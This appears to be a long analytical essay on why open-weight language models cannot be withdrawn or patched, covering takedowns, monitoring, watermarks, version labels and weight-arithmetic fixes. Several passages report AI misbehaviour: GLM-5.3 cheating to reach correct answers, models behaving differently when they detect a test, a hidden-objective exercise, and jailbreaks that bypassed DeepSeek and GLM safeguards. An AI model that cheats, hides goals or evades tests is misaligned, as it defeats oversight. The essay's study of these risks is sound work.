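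On April 15, 2024, a team at Microsoft Research Asia released WizardLM-2, a family of language models. The largest one available was a fine-tune of Mixtral 8x22B, an open-weight model by the French company Mistral. Microsoft deleted the release from GitHub and Hugging Face the same day or the next. Android Authority reported that the team then apologised for having "accidentally missed" toxicity testing, which checks whether a model produces insults, threats and similar text. According to The Information, as quoted by Slashdot, Microsoft's rules require its Deployment Safety Board to approve a model before release.

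404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test* reported that several people had already downloaded the weights and re-uploaded them to both sites. Microsoft had released the weights under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone redistribute them.

More than two years later, the model was still easy to get:

- In July 2026 Hugging Face's *WizardLM 2 8x22B* page, a re-upload by a private user, showed 9,808 downloads in the previous month.
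- Another user had made a quantized version on Hugging Face from that re-upload, and listed the re-upload as the original model.
- In April 2026 Ollama still offered the model in two sizes, with its download counter at about 615,000.
- In May 2026 the hosting company behind Featherless' *WizardLM 2 8x22B* (2024) was still serving the re-upload to customers.

The WizardLM-2 family also included a model with 70 billion parameters. Ollama's page still listed it as "coming soon" two years after the announcement, apparently because Microsoft had not published those weights before it withdrew the release. Microsoft could withhold that model, but it could not recall the two it had made public for a few hours.

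Microsoft's withdrawal of WizardLM-2 may even have helped the model spread. OctoAI, a hosting company that had put the model online just before Microsoft deleted it, described many new mirrors and a surge of interest from Reddit users who assumed the model must be toxic.

OctoAI kept WizardLM-2 online and asked a testing company, Vijil, to test it for toxicity. The model passed 98.3% of 9,900 prompts, compared with 89.5% for the Mixtral model it was built on. OctoAI had a commercial interest in a good score, and the tests covered only toxicity, but the results don't suggest that Microsoft had released an unusually harmful model. If the model had failed badly, Microsoft would have had no better way to get the copies back.

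In both cases, the reporting describes a developer deleting its own page and mentions no effort to remove the mirrors. Hugging Face could have deleted the mirrors on its own site, so these cases don't show how much a host could remove if it tried.

A third case suggests that one host acting alone would also struggle to withdraw models from circulation. Under pressure from payment processors, Civitai banned models designed to recreate real people's likenesses. It gave the uploaders some notice, and its users organised on the chat service Discord to archive the models. 404 Media later found over 5,000 of the banned models on Hugging Face.

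### The chance of removing every copy

A simple calculation helps explain why these withdrawals failed. If a model has n public copies, and each has an independent probability r of being removed, the probability that all of them disappear is rⁿ.

The average uncensored model in the 10a Labs study has one original and 2.4 repackaged copies, or 3.4 copies in total. If each removal has a 90% chance of success, the probability of removing every copy is about 0.70. For the producer whose models averaged 9.4 repackaged copies, the total is 10.4 and the probability falls to 0.33, with about one copy of each model surviving on average.

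| Number of copies | r = 0.5 | r = 0.9 | r = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4 | 0.09 | 0.70 | 0.97 |
| 10.4 | 0.0007 | 0.33 | 0.90 |
| 50 | practically 0 | 0.005 | 0.61 |

The values of r are illustrative, since nobody has measured how often such removals succeed. A rate of 90% would be high for a campaign that had to persuade many account holders and several hosts.

The assumption of independence probably understates the chance of clearing public copies. Many copies sit in the same account or on the same site, so a single decision can remove all of them. Triangle104's 936 copies disappeared together. At the extreme, if one decision applied to every copy, the probability of clearing them all would be r, or 0.9 in the example, however many copies there were.

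Private copies have a much larger effect in the opposite direction. Suppose that 50 people have also downloaded the average uncensored model, and that each has a 0.9 probability of deleting it on request. The chance that every copy disappears, public and private, is then 0.70 × 0.005, or less than half a percent. This estimate is too high for a popular model, which has far more than 50 downloaders, most of them unknown to the developer, and anyone who downloaded it to misuse it has no reason to comply.

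Re-uploads lower the figure further because they increase n while removals are under way. If news of a takedown leads two people to upload their private copies, those have to be removed too, and at the same 90% rate the chance of clearing all the public copies drops from 0.70 to 0.57. One surviving copy is enough for copying to start again, as the quantized WizardLM-2 made from a re-upload shows.

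### What a takedown achieves

A takedown can still make a model harder to get, mainly for casual users. When Runway deleted its repository, programs that fetched Stable Diffusion 1.5 from that address could no longer download it. In the forum thread *License Agreement Error*, the user aki0327 asked for help after finding an error page in place of the model and its licence. Another user replied with the address of a mirror.

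This obstacle is small, but it can matter to people with only a passing interest. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications on GitHub that use or recommend uncensored models, and judged a quarter of them explicitly malicious. Developers were adding about 30 a month in mid-2024 and between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. The increase began in mid-2025, as Ollama's library matured, several months before the surge in new uncensored models. Ollama is mentioned in the instructions for 43% of the applications, and downloading directly from Hugging Face in only 14%.

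10a Labs concludes that the use of these models depends more on how easy they are to install than on how many exist. If so, removing a model from the most convenient library could reduce its use even though copies remain elsewhere. The evidence for the conclusion is mostly timing, and interest in all kinds of AI applications was growing in the same period.

The download figures for Stable Diffusion 1.5 are also consistent with the removal having had some effect. In November 2025 the main mirror on Hugging Face showed 2.36 million downloads over the previous 30 days, compared with over 6 million for Runway's page in the month before its removal. But the model was three years old by then and newer image generators had overtaken it, so downloads would probably have fallen anyway. The mirror's count also leaves out other re-uploads, copies on Civitai and people still using files they had saved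 before August 2024.

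## How faults are found when the developer cannot see the use

Nobody can fix or withdraw a faulty model until somebody notices the fault. When a model runs on the developer's machines, every request passes through them and can leave a record. The developer sees none of the requests people make to downloaded copies, so it has to learn about faults in other ways.

### What an API provider sees

Suppose the hospital had used an API-served model for its discharge letters instead of downloading Llama. If the contract allowed logging, the provider would have a copy of each request and draft letter. When a doctor complained about a wrong drug name, the provider could find the conversation through the hospital's account, rerun it, and search other accounts for the same mistake. The provider can also use account records to spot patterns of abuse. Twenty questions about network security may each look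 harmless alone but suspicious when one customer asks them all in an evening.

Logs have weaknesses too. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) gathered them for the US standards agency NIST from three workshops and a review of 87 papers, in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*. The provider often can't tell from usage logs what a user intends. It may also have no correct answer to check the model's against. In the hospital's case, the provider would see a plausible letter naming a plausible drug. When another company builds an app on the model, the developer may learn how people use it only if that company monitors the use and passes on what it finds.

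Developers who publish a model's weights lose most of even this evidence. One workshop participant called open-weight models "harder to monitor and impossible to retract". Tse and colleagues, some of whom work for Z.ai, the Chinese developer of the open-weight GLM models, make the same point at length. They list several indirect signals that developers can use in place of logs, but concede that these "do not close the visibility gap".

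### The developer's own hosted version

Many open-weight developers, including Z.ai and DeepSeek, also serve their models through an API. The hosted model and an unmodified download can have the same weights, so a fault found in the hosted logs probably exists in the downloaded copies too. Logs from heavy use can also reveal rare faults that testing would probably miss. A fault that occurs once in a million conversations should appear about ten times in ten million logged ones, whereas a tester who tries 1,000 prompts has a 0.1% chance of seeing it.

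However, hosted customers differ from the people who download a model. Users are least likely to send a hosted service confidential material, such as the hospital's patient records. People planning to misuse a model also have a reason to run it privately.

The hosted logs also cannot show faults that a derivative's maker has introduced. Tse and colleagues note that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data can unintentionally weaken a model's safeguards. If that happened at the hospital, Meta's hosted service would show nothing unusual.

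### Scanning public derivatives

A developer or host can look for such faults by downloading public derivatives and running the same tests on each, but this is laborious. Casper and colleagues list evaluating thousands of models as an unsolved problem, because the models vary in design, new ones arrive constantly, and thorough tests are expensive. They point out that Hugging Face struggles to identify even the models that break its own content rules.

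Searching names and descriptions takes less work than running the models, and 10a Labs found thousands of uncensored models that way. But it works only when uploaders say what they changed, and a derivative that mixes up drug names by accident will not have a label saying so. Running the models would reveal the problem only if someone had included drug names in the tests. No scan can find a derivative that its owner never uploads.

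### Watermarks and fingerprints

A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern in a model's output. If a developer finds a batch of fraudulent messages, a watermark could show that its model wrote them.

In one well-known scheme, KGW, a secret key and the previous token together select a random quarter of the vocabulary, and the model leans slightly towards those tokens. Someone with the key can count how many of the selected tokens a text contains. For a text of T tokens containing g selected ones, where γ is the selected share of the vocabulary, the test statistic is

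z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ)).

With γ = 0.25, an ordinary text of 200 tokens should contain about 50 selected tokens, with a standard deviation of about 6. A text with 80 selected tokens has a z-score of 4.9, which would almost never happen by chance.

API providers watermark text by biasing the model's word choices as it generates. Anyone who runs the model themselves can skip that step, so open-weight developers have to build the watermark into the weights. They can train the model to imitate a watermarked one, or use GaussMark, which adds a secret pattern of small random changes to some of the weights.

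Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs*, tested whether such marks survive the changes users commonly make to a model. They watermarked Llama 2 7B, modified it, generated 100 passages of 200 tokens, and measured how many the detector recognised at a 5% false-alarm rate.

| Change to the model | KGW, learned by imitation | GaussMark |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 99% |
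| Quantization to 4 bits (NF4 method) | 98% | 97% |
| Deleting half the weights (WANDA method) | 100% | 97% |
| Equal merge with the unmarked original | 50% | 68% |
| Full fine-tuning on web text, 500 steps | 35% | 48% |
| Full fine-tuning on web text, 2,500 steps | 22% | 29% |

The watermarks in this study survived quantization and pruning almost intact, although Casper and colleagues cite it as evidence that these changes can make watermarks undetectable. Fine-tuning and merging did damage them. The merging test was harsher than most real merges, which usually combine models that all descend from the watermarked one. But vulnerability to fine-tuning is a serious weakness because fine-tuning is so common.

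Newer methods have improved on these results. *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* (2026) presents the first watermark designed to survive merging. *OpenStamp* (2026) introduces a watermark that holds up better under fine-tuning than the three it was compared with, although all four weakened.

False alarms limit what a developer can do with a watermark even when it survives. If a developer scanned a million online posts, of which its model wrote 1,000, a detector with the rates for the unmodified model would correctly flag 990 posts and wrongly flag 49,950. Only about 2% of its flags would be right. A stricter threshold would cut the false alarms but miss more of the model's posts, especially short ones.

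A fingerprint identifies the model rather than the text it produces. For example, a developer can train its model to give an odd, fixed reply to a secret phrase, then send that phrase to a chatbot it suspects of running the model. This could help when users complain about an app whose maker doesn't disclose which model it uses. Fine-tuning can weaken fingerprints.

Both methods show where something came from, but somebody still has to recognise that it is faulty. They also work only if the developer can see the text or reach the service. The hospital's letters go to patients and their doctors, so Meta would have no opportunity to check them for a watermark.

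### Inferring a model's ancestry

Developers can also trace derivatives without planting anything in advance. Fine-tuning usually changes each weight only slightly, so a derivative's weights are far closer to its parent's than to those of a separately trained model. Researchers have built statistical tests for whether two models are independent and reconstructed family trees of models from their weights alone.

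Testing whether one model descends from another would help once someone finds a fault in a base model, because the developer could look for descendants whose uploaders never recorded their origin. Testing one pair of models takes little compute. According to Casper and colleagues, charting how all the models on Hugging Face are related would take millions of comparisons, but a developer looking only for its own model's descendants would need one comparison per uploaded model.

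The methods work best on a fine-tune with a single parent. They work less well on merges, on small models trained to imitate larger ones of a different design, and on models whose origin someone has disguised. Most also need the derivative's weights, so they can't be used on private copies.

A technique called proof of training would let a developer show cryptographically that a model went through a particular process, such as a round of safety training. People who later receive the model could then check the claim themselves. The technique currently takes far too much computation to be practical for large models.

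Developers seem to make little use of provenance methods. Casper and colleagues read the technical reports for ten of the most downloaded open-weight model families of 2025 and found no mention of such methods. Some developers may use them without saying so.

### Incident reports

The remaining option is for people to report what went wrong. Public collections of incidents include the AI Incident Database and a monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. In principle, a report can come from anyone, including a hospital that uses an unpublished, modified version of the model.

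Rao and colleagues found the system immature. Each database has its own criteria, and no central body takes reports. Workshop participants said they didn't know where to report a model's bad behaviour, as opposed to an ordinary security hole. They also said that incident monitoring depends heavily on news coverage, which favours dramatic failures over routine ones, and that organisations have little incentive to report their own failures.

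Open weights add another difficulty, because the person harmed may not know which model was involved. A patient who receives the wrong drug would complain to the hospital. The hospital would have to trace the error to its software, then work out whether it came from Llama, the fine-tuning or the quantization, before it could tell Meta anything useful.

### The case for many examiners

The comparison so far favours the API provider, but it leaves out what people can do with the weights. In November 2024, Columbia University and the software organisation Mozilla brought together more than 45 researchers, engineers and policy specialists to discuss openness and safety. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) reports the group's conclusion that openness can make AI safer by allowing independent scrutiny and by letting many people build protections instead of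 leaving the job to one company.

Part of their argument is technical. As an example of what access to a model's internals allows, they cite Gemma Scope, a set of tools Google published for breaking down the internal activity of its Gemma 2 models into parts that people may be able to interpret. Even a model's raw probability scores help, since some standard measures of accuracy require them and many APIs don't supply them. Testers who hold the weights also avoid unexpected updates, so they can return to the same checkpoint to confirm a fault.

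The rest of the argument comes from computer security. François and colleagues quote the US cybersecurity agency CISA, which says security specialists generally believe that publishing security tools helps defenders more than attackers, partly because attackers often get the tools anyway.

Examiners who have a model's weights may still miss important faults. Rao and colleagues cite an exercise in which teams searched a model for a hidden objective. Their success depended heavily on having samples of the training data, which most open-weight releases leave out. Tse and colleagues also favour outside scrutiny, but say its benefits depend on people having the skills and coordination to act on what they find.

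A more serious objection is that the developer of an open-weight model cannot patch existing copies after someone finds a fault. Researchers who find a security flaw in ordinary software often tell its maker privately and publish once there is a patch. With an open-weight model, publishing the fault alerts attackers to a weakness that existing copies will keep, while staying silent leaves the users of those copies unaware of it.

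The risk of publicizing a fault depends on the fault. Every hospital using a model that confuses two drugs would benefit from a warning, and an attacker would gain nothing from it. But an attacker can immediately use a way around the model's safeguards. François and colleagues focus on accidental harm and misuse by people with little skill, and largely exclude skilled, determined attackers. Their case is strong for the faults they had in mind, but it does not answer the objection that publicizing a way around safeguards helps attackers.

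### Two outside tests

In May 2026 the safety nonprofit FAR.AI published *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026), a test of the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The researchers asked the model for help with terrorism, cyberattacks, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It refused every direct request, but when they tried to get around its safeguards, they succeeded 98 to 100% of the time in every area. One of their techniques, which someone had posted on social media for the earlier DeepSeek-V3.2, worked on the new model unchanged.

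Struppek and colleagues ran their whole test through DeepSeek's official API, so it does not show that outsiders need the weights to find this kind of fault. FAR.AI has found similar weaknesses in closed models from Google and xAI. The result almost certainly also applies to downloaded copies, since they have the same safety training and none of the filters a hosted service might add.

DeepSeek could not repair downloaded copies, so it could only add filters to its API and train a more resistant successor. FAR.AI's disclosure policy reflects this limit. The organization reports weaknesses to developers when they can patch them, and shares unpatched or unpatchable ones with the wider community. The earlier weakness was public, so detection was not the main obstacle. DeepSeek either did not try to fix the weakness in the new model or tried and failed.

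SaferAI, another nonprofit, tested Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* relays the results from TechCrunch. GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks involving offensive hacking or biology with possible military or terrorist uses. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not complete the hacking benchmark on it.

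Several other groups examined GLM-5.2. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) finished its assessment 22 days after the release, with more mixed findings than SaferAI's. It found that the model would help develop cyberattacks and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models did, but might resist manipulation better than other Chinese open-weight models. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured the model's hacking ability, as did the security company Irregular, which ran its own copy for *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. Advocates of openness predict this kind of scrutiny, but these groups concentrated on dangerous abilities and safeguards rather than everyday mistakes.

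Z.ai, too, could add protections only to its own hosted service. It had published no safety framework for the model and did not answer TechCrunch's questions. It was more cautious with the next version, GLM-5.3, and held back its weights for two weeks of safety work (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques usually defeated the safeguards even after this work. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but their result is in line with the earlier tests of GLM-5.2.

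Outsiders also found faults in GLM-5.3 unrelated to refusing requests. In late October, Irregular reported that the model repeatedly ignored instructions, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). It also cheated to reach correct answers, according to Pogorelec's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). By then, people had been able to download the weights and build on them for about two months.

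### The faults that go unnoticed

API providers tend to miss faults that their users fail to recognise, and even faults that users enjoy, such as GPT-4o's flattery. They can also overlook problems that only a study of the model's internals would reveal, because few people outside the company can access them.

Faults in open-weight models are most likely to escape notice when outside tests don't reproduce them. Some are too rare to appear in a few thousand prompts. Others emerge only in long sessions, as happened with OpenAI's long-running model. Some models also behave differently when they detect a test, and an outside examiner has no logs of ordinary use to compare with the results. When someone spreads misuse over many innocent-looking requests, the developer has no account history to examine. Faults in private derivatives are the hardest to find because often only the owner can look for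 them.

Both arrangements are poor at detecting harm that is spread thinly across many people. If a model slightly understated the risks of a common medicine to everyone who asked, each answer could look acceptable in a log or a test, and no patient would have an incident to report.

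## Getting a corrected version into existing copies and derivatives

Tse and colleagues write that updates to open-weight models "only work if downstream developers voluntarily adopt them". A fix therefore reaches only those holders of the weights who hear about it and think it is worth installing.

### What a developer can do

Developers often publish a corrected checkpoint as a separate model with its own page. The old page stays up, and any program that fetches the old model by name keeps fetching it until someone notices the new model and changes the name in the program.

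A developer can instead replace the files on the existing page. Software that downloads a model from Hugging Face usually gets the newest files under that name, so later users receive the repair without knowing there was a fault. This works like the aliases that API providers use, but it doesn't update saved copies, mirrors or derivatives.

Posting a warning takes less effort, but it reaches only people who look at the page. Asking hosting companies to switch can achieve more, because a host that agrees can move all its customers to the new checkpoint at once, as Groq does with old versions of Llama.

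The correction can also be much smaller than a checkpoint. In *Patching LLMs Like Software*, Arif, Murugesan and colleagues (2025) propose that developers send customers a "patch" of 50 artificial tokens, which the customer's software places before every input. They train the patch to make the faulty model imitate a safer one, and then to prefer the safer model's answers to its own. For Llama 2 7B, the patch adds about 200,000 parameters (0.003%), which fit in less than a megabyte. In tests on toxic language, gender bias and harmful requests, patched models came close to the safer models they imitated. Instructing the original model to be safe helped much less.

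A patch this small saves the holder from downloading a new model, but the holder still has to install it. The original weights don't change, and anyone who prefers the old behaviour can leave the patch out.

### Fixes that spread well

Some faults are in the small files that come with the weights, rather than in the weights themselves. A tokenizer splits text into the units a model processes, and a chat template puts a conversation in the format the model was trained on. A mistake in either can make a good model ramble, repeat itself or fail to stop.

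In January 2025, Unsloth, a company that makes fine-tuning software, found mistakes of this kind in Microsoft's Phi-4. It published corrected copies, and Microsoft then adopted the fixes in its repository. Such a repair changes a few lines of text, users can see within minutes that the answers have improved, and almost nobody has a reason to keep the fault. Groups that repackage popular models can include the corrected files in their versions, so people who never visit the developer's page get the fix too.

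Repairs to the weights are harder to spread because they require a large download, and the person installing them may not see the improvement. For example, a hospital whose model confuses two drugs once in several thousand letters would notice no difference on the day it installed the repair.

### Version labels

In ordinary software, version numbers show what kind of change to expect. A move from 2.3.1 to 2.3.2 normally means a bug fix that is safe to install, while a move to 3.0 means that something may break. Hugging Face had no such system when *Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face* (Ajibode, Bangash and colleagues, 2024) examined 52,227 language models there, and only 6.64% of them had a version number in their name.

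Where models had version numbers, the numbers were not very informative. Models with a new major version, such as v2, differed from their predecessors in more ways than those with a new minor version, such as v1.1. But the kinds of change did not differ significantly between the two, so someone with a copy could not tell from the number whether an update repaired a fault or added a feature.

Many changes had no label. Ajibode and colleagues counted 524,419 changes to weight files, but only 3,471 models with a version in their name. The gap overstates the number of unannounced versions, because they counted every altered file as a possible new version, even if the change barely affected the model's answers. Still, someone holding a copy would often have had to compare weight files to find out whether it contained a repair.

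These figures are from 2024, and large developers now usually number their main releases. The problem is probably worse for derivatives, because a fine-tune's version number may not show which version of the base model it came from.

### How quickly old models fall out of use

Faulty copies would matter less if people abandoned old models quickly, and the most popular models do change fast. *What do we know about Hugging Face?* (Jones, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) compared the 1,000 most downloaded models at four dates between June 2022 and April 2024. About half the list changed from one date to the next, and 2,535 different models appeared on it. The equivalent list for NPM, the main library of JavaScript packages, included only 1,127 different packages.

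A model that leaves the top 1,000 may still be in use, however. *Forecasting Open-Weight AI Model Growth on HuggingFace* (2025) describes a typical pattern of a burst of interest followed by sustained but diminishing use. *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science* (Trišović, 2026) gives a longer view of that decline, tracing the use of 62 models, open and closed, through more than 108,000 scientific papers that cited them. It counts a paper only if the researchers used the model to produce their results, and defines a model's lifespan as the time its yearly use stayed above half its peak.

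Each later release year was associated with a 23% shorter lifespan. Models released in 2019 peaked after 4.0 years, and those released in 2023 after 1.5 years. Because the data end in 2025, any peak observed for the newest models had to be early, but the trend held when Trišović included only models that had been out for longer. Release year was a better predictor of lifespan than whether the weights were open.

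Even 1.5 years is a long delay for a correction. If a developer finds a fault three months after release and publishes a better model, scientists' use of the faulty one may keep rising for another year. Publication delays explain some of this rise, because a paper can appear long after researchers ran the model.

### Old versions on people's own servers

The best recent evidence on updating is about people who run models themselves. For *Ollama in the Wild*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) scanned the internet daily from February 2025 to February 2026 for publicly accessible Ollama servers. They found 152,137 addresses and recorded each server's Ollama version and models.

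The researchers checked how many servers installed five of Ollama's published security fixes. For each fix, they followed the servers that were out of date on the day it was released or, for older fixes, on the first day with version data. By the end of the study, between 0.43% and 2.90% of these servers had upgraded, and another 30 to 65% had disappeared from the scans. The rest, which works out to between about a third and 70% depending on the fix, still had the security hole.

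The overall share of servers lacking one of the 2025 fixes fell from 55% to 24% in seven months, mostly because old servers disappeared and new ones arrived with newer software. But for each fix, between 882 and 1,796 addresses first appeared after the starting date running a version without it. The most common version over the whole year dated from 2024 and lacked all five fixes.

Superseded models were just as persistent. Meta released Llama 3 in April 2024 and Llama 3.1 three months later. In the scans, which began in 2025, the default Llama 3 download made up 2.8% of models seen and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 made up 3.0%. The older model appeared on 360 of the 362 days with data.

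Upgrading Ollama is easier than replacing a model, since the new version can usually run the same models. If so few people do even that, few are likely to replace their weights. But people who leave a server open to the internet are probably more careless than most. The study also identified servers by their addresses, so it would count one that upgraded and changed address as having disappeared. The true rate of upgrading is therefore probably higher than 3%, especially in organisations with staff whose job is to maintain software.

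### Why holders keep a faulty version

Some holders want the fix and will install it when they have time, but the behavior of API customers suggests that this can take a while. Most of the developers in Kim's study changed models only after the old one had shut down, even though the provider had given them a deadline. Someone with downloaded weights has no deadline, and no shutdown error will prompt them to switch.

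Others never hear of the fix. In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) studied 16,977 models on Hugging Face that a public security database had flagged, for example because their files could run hidden code when opened. They searched GitHub for the models' names and found 3,757 of them, or 22.1%, in at least one project. More than 5,000 GitHub projects and over 1,200 Hugging Face applications mentioned a flagged model.

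One flagged sentiment classifier had over 655,000 downloads, was named in 449 projects, and had 24 fine-tunes. The flag was public, but nothing prompts a developer whose program loads the model automatically to look for it. Nguyen and colleagues also looked for recurring patterns in the code that used flagged models, and none of the patterns included developers checking where the model came from.

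The study shows that a model can have a public warning and still be widely used, but it does not establish that developers ignored the warnings. Some may have written their code before the flag appeared and then abandoned the project. A flag also means that a scanner found something unsafe, which does not prove an attack.

A third group knows about the fix but has done too much work on the old version to switch. The hospital from the earlier example chose its settings, trained its fine-tune and tested the result on one checkpoint. It would have to repeat all of that work on a new base model, which might also introduce new errors. Trišović notes that a successor's outputs may not be comparable with the original's, so researchers halfway through a study have good reason to stay with the version they started with.

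Finally, some people prefer the uncorrected version. Someone who runs an uncensored model would see a fix that restored refusals as damage. An attacker who has found a way around a model's safeguards will keep the copy on which it works. Better announcements and easier installation won't persuade these people to update, though they help users who haven't heard of a fix or are tied to an old version.

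### Faults that fine-tunes inherit

A fine-tuned model keeps whatever further training does not change, including most of its base model's faults. *One Leak Away* (2025) found that attacks developed on a base model also worked on models fine-tuned from it.

Repairs to the original model do not pass down to fine-tunes in the same way, because whoever makes a fine-tune copies the original weights once, and nothing connects the two models afterwards.

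The maker of a derivative can repeat the fine-tuning on the corrected base. This is the cleanest solution if they still have the training data, the settings and the computing power. But many derivatives come from people who made one model and moved on. Users of those derivatives have the weights but usually not the training data, so they cannot repeat the fine-tuning themselves.

### Adding the difference

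There is a shortcut that needs no training data. Since each model is a list of numbers, one can subtract the old base from the fixed base to isolate the repair, and then add the result to the fine-tune:

new fine-tune = old fine-tune + (fixed base − old base).

Suppose a weight is 0.50 in the old base, 0.53 in the fixed base and 0.48 in the hospital's fine-tune. The repair raised it by 0.03, so it becomes 0.51 in the new fine-tune. A program does this for every weight in the model, which takes minutes or hours and needs no training run.

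The same sum can be written as

new fine-tune = fixed base + (old fine-tune − old base),

which describes adding the hospital's specialisation to the corrected model. Both versions give 0.51. The method works to the extent that the repair and the specialisation do not interfere with each other.

In *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*, Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025) tested this on successive releases of Llama. They took the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.0 Instruct, which Meta had already trained to follow instructions, and fine-tuned it separately in Malagasy, Sinhala and Turkish. They then added the resulting weight changes to Llama 3.1 Instruct without further training and measured accuracy on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge in each language.

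| Model | Malagasy | Sinhala | Turkish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.0 Instruct, fine-tuned | 30.8% | 29.0% | 43.2% |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct, no fine-tuning | 27.6% | 33.0% | 27.7% |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct plus the transferred changes | 32.3% | 32.3% | 43.2% |

In Turkish, adding the old fine-tune's changes to the new release preserved the specialisation completely. In Malagasy, the combined model scored higher than both of the models it was made from. In Sinhala, the new release already scored higher than the old fine-tune, and adding the old changes slightly lowered its score.

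These results are encouraging for someone who wants to move a fine-tune to a newer base. They are weaker evidence that the fine-tune would also gain a repair made in that base, because the test measured knowledge in a language and Llama 3.1 was a general upgrade. The Turkish score did not change after the transfer, so that test provides no evidence that the model gained anything from the new base.

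Transferring changes between versions can also carry over old limitations. In another experiment, Lin and colleagues took the changes that had turned the plain Llama 3.0 into its Instruct version and added them to the plain Llama 3.1. The result followed instructions slightly better than Meta's own Llama 3.1 Instruct, scoring 83.3% against 80.5%. But on a test of competition mathematics it scored 29.9%, close to the old Instruct model's 28.8% and far below the new one's 50.3%. Meta had evidently made much of the improvement in mathematics during the later instruction training, which this transfer left out. A holder therefore has to know at which stage the developer made a repair, and subtract the right pair of models.

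### Restoring refusals

Researchers have also used weight arithmetic to fix safety faults, mostly to restore safeguards that fine-tuning had weakened. In those cases, they derive the repair from the original model, which still refuses harmful requests.

*LSSF* (2026) describes how to isolate a model's safeguards as a difference in weights. One trains a copy of a safe model on harmful questions with compliant answers until it stops refusing. Subtracting the copy's weights from the original's gives a "safety vector", which one can add to a fine-tune. *LSSF* keeps only a compact part of this vector, so that adding it disturbs less of what else the fine-tune has learned.

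In *Language Models are Homer Simpson!* (2024), adding a safety vector to fine-tuned models cut the share of harmful answers from 17.86% to 4.57%, with little loss of performance on their tasks. The experiments did not include large models such as the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, or test whether a vector from one model would work on another.

Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, tested a related method on medical, legal and financial models that other people had published. They first record the base model's internal activity while it reads harmful requests and while it reads harmless ones. The difference between the two averages is a "refusal direction", r, a pattern of activity that leads the model to refuse. They then change a weight matrix W in the fine-tune to

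W′ = W + α r rᵀ W̃,

where α sets the strength of the repair and W̃ is the part of W most active on harmful requests. Restricting the change to that part is meant to leave ordinary answers alone.

In a preliminary test, they applied the change to the whole matrix of a medical version of Llama 2 7B. The repair cut the success rate of an automated attack, which searches for text that defeats a model's refusals, from 31% to 4%. When they took the refusal direction from the fine-tune itself instead of the base model, the attack still succeeded 25% of the time. Apparently the base model had kept a cleaner version of the direction, and the fine-tune was still similar enough for it to work there. On one of the other attacks, the success rate rose from 1.4% to 2.8% after the repair.

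All three methods restore something the base model could already do. In the hospital's case, the base model itself contains the error, so the fix would have to come from a later checkpoint. Adding the difference between the two should work in principle, but none of these experiments tested whether a developer's correction of a specific factual error carried over to a fine-tune.

### When the arithmetic fails

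Adding one model's fine-tuning changes to another model works only if the two are closely related. Lin and colleagues showed this with OLMo 2 7B, whose developer has published checkpoints from different stages of its training. They fine-tuned five of these checkpoints on the same mathematics problems, then added the resulting weight changes from one checkpoint to another.

The last of the five checkpoints scored 65.5% on school-level word problems before any fine-tuning. Adding the changes learned by fine-tuning the checkpoint just before it raised the score to 77.1%, slightly higher than fine-tuning it directly did. Adding the changes learned on the earliest checkpoint lowered the score to 19.6%. Both sets of changes came from the same training data, but the earliest checkpoint differed too much from the last for its changes to work there.

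A further round of fine-tuning brought the damaged model up to 78.6%. So the transfer can still be a useful starting point, but only for someone with the data and equipment to train.

A developer that trains its next model from scratch creates a similar problem. Even if the new model has the same design, its weights don't correspond to the old ones, so subtracting one set from the other gives a meaningless result. *Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release* (2025) addresses this by lining up the internal parts of the two models, so that a fine-tune can move to a newly trained base without more data. It also warns that users need to check updated models for new biases and errors. If the new model has a different number of layers or weights, the two sets of weights can't simply be added or subtracted.

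For a merged model, the right amount of the repair to add depends on how much of the faulty base the merge contains. If someone merged two fine-tunes of that base in equal parts, each contains the whole base plus its own changes, so their average also contains the whole base, and adding the full repair is correct. If only one of the two came from the faulty base, the merge contains half of it, and half the repair would be the natural amount. Many merging methods are more complicated than an average, and uploaders do not always record how they made the merge, so the right amount may be impossible to work out.

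The difference cannot repair a distilled model, which is a smaller model trained to imitate a larger one's answers. The distilled model may have learned to confuse the same two drugs, but it has its own weights, so a change computed from the larger model's weights does not fit it. Its maker would have to train it again on answers from the corrected model.

Quantization compresses a model by rounding its weights, and the rounding can erase a small repair. The holder should therefore repair the full-precision fine-tune and quantize it again, but someone who downloaded only the quantized file may not have the full-precision version.

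Even if the correction was made for the version the hospital fine-tuned, the fine-tuning can counteract it. If the hospital's letters confused the same drugs, training on them would have strengthened the error, and the developer's correction might be too weak to overcome it. After the update, the hospital would have to retest the drug names and everything else it relies on the model to do.

### How much exposure remains

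A simple calculation shows how these obstacles affect the number of faulty copies. Its figures are illustrative, because nobody has measured them for a real repair to an open-weight model.

Suppose that 70% of holders are willing to update, and that half of those who have not yet done so update every 60 days. The other 30% never update, whether because they don't hear of the fix, can't use it or don't want it. The share of copies still faulty after t days is

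F(t) = 0.30 + 0.70 × 2^(−t/60).

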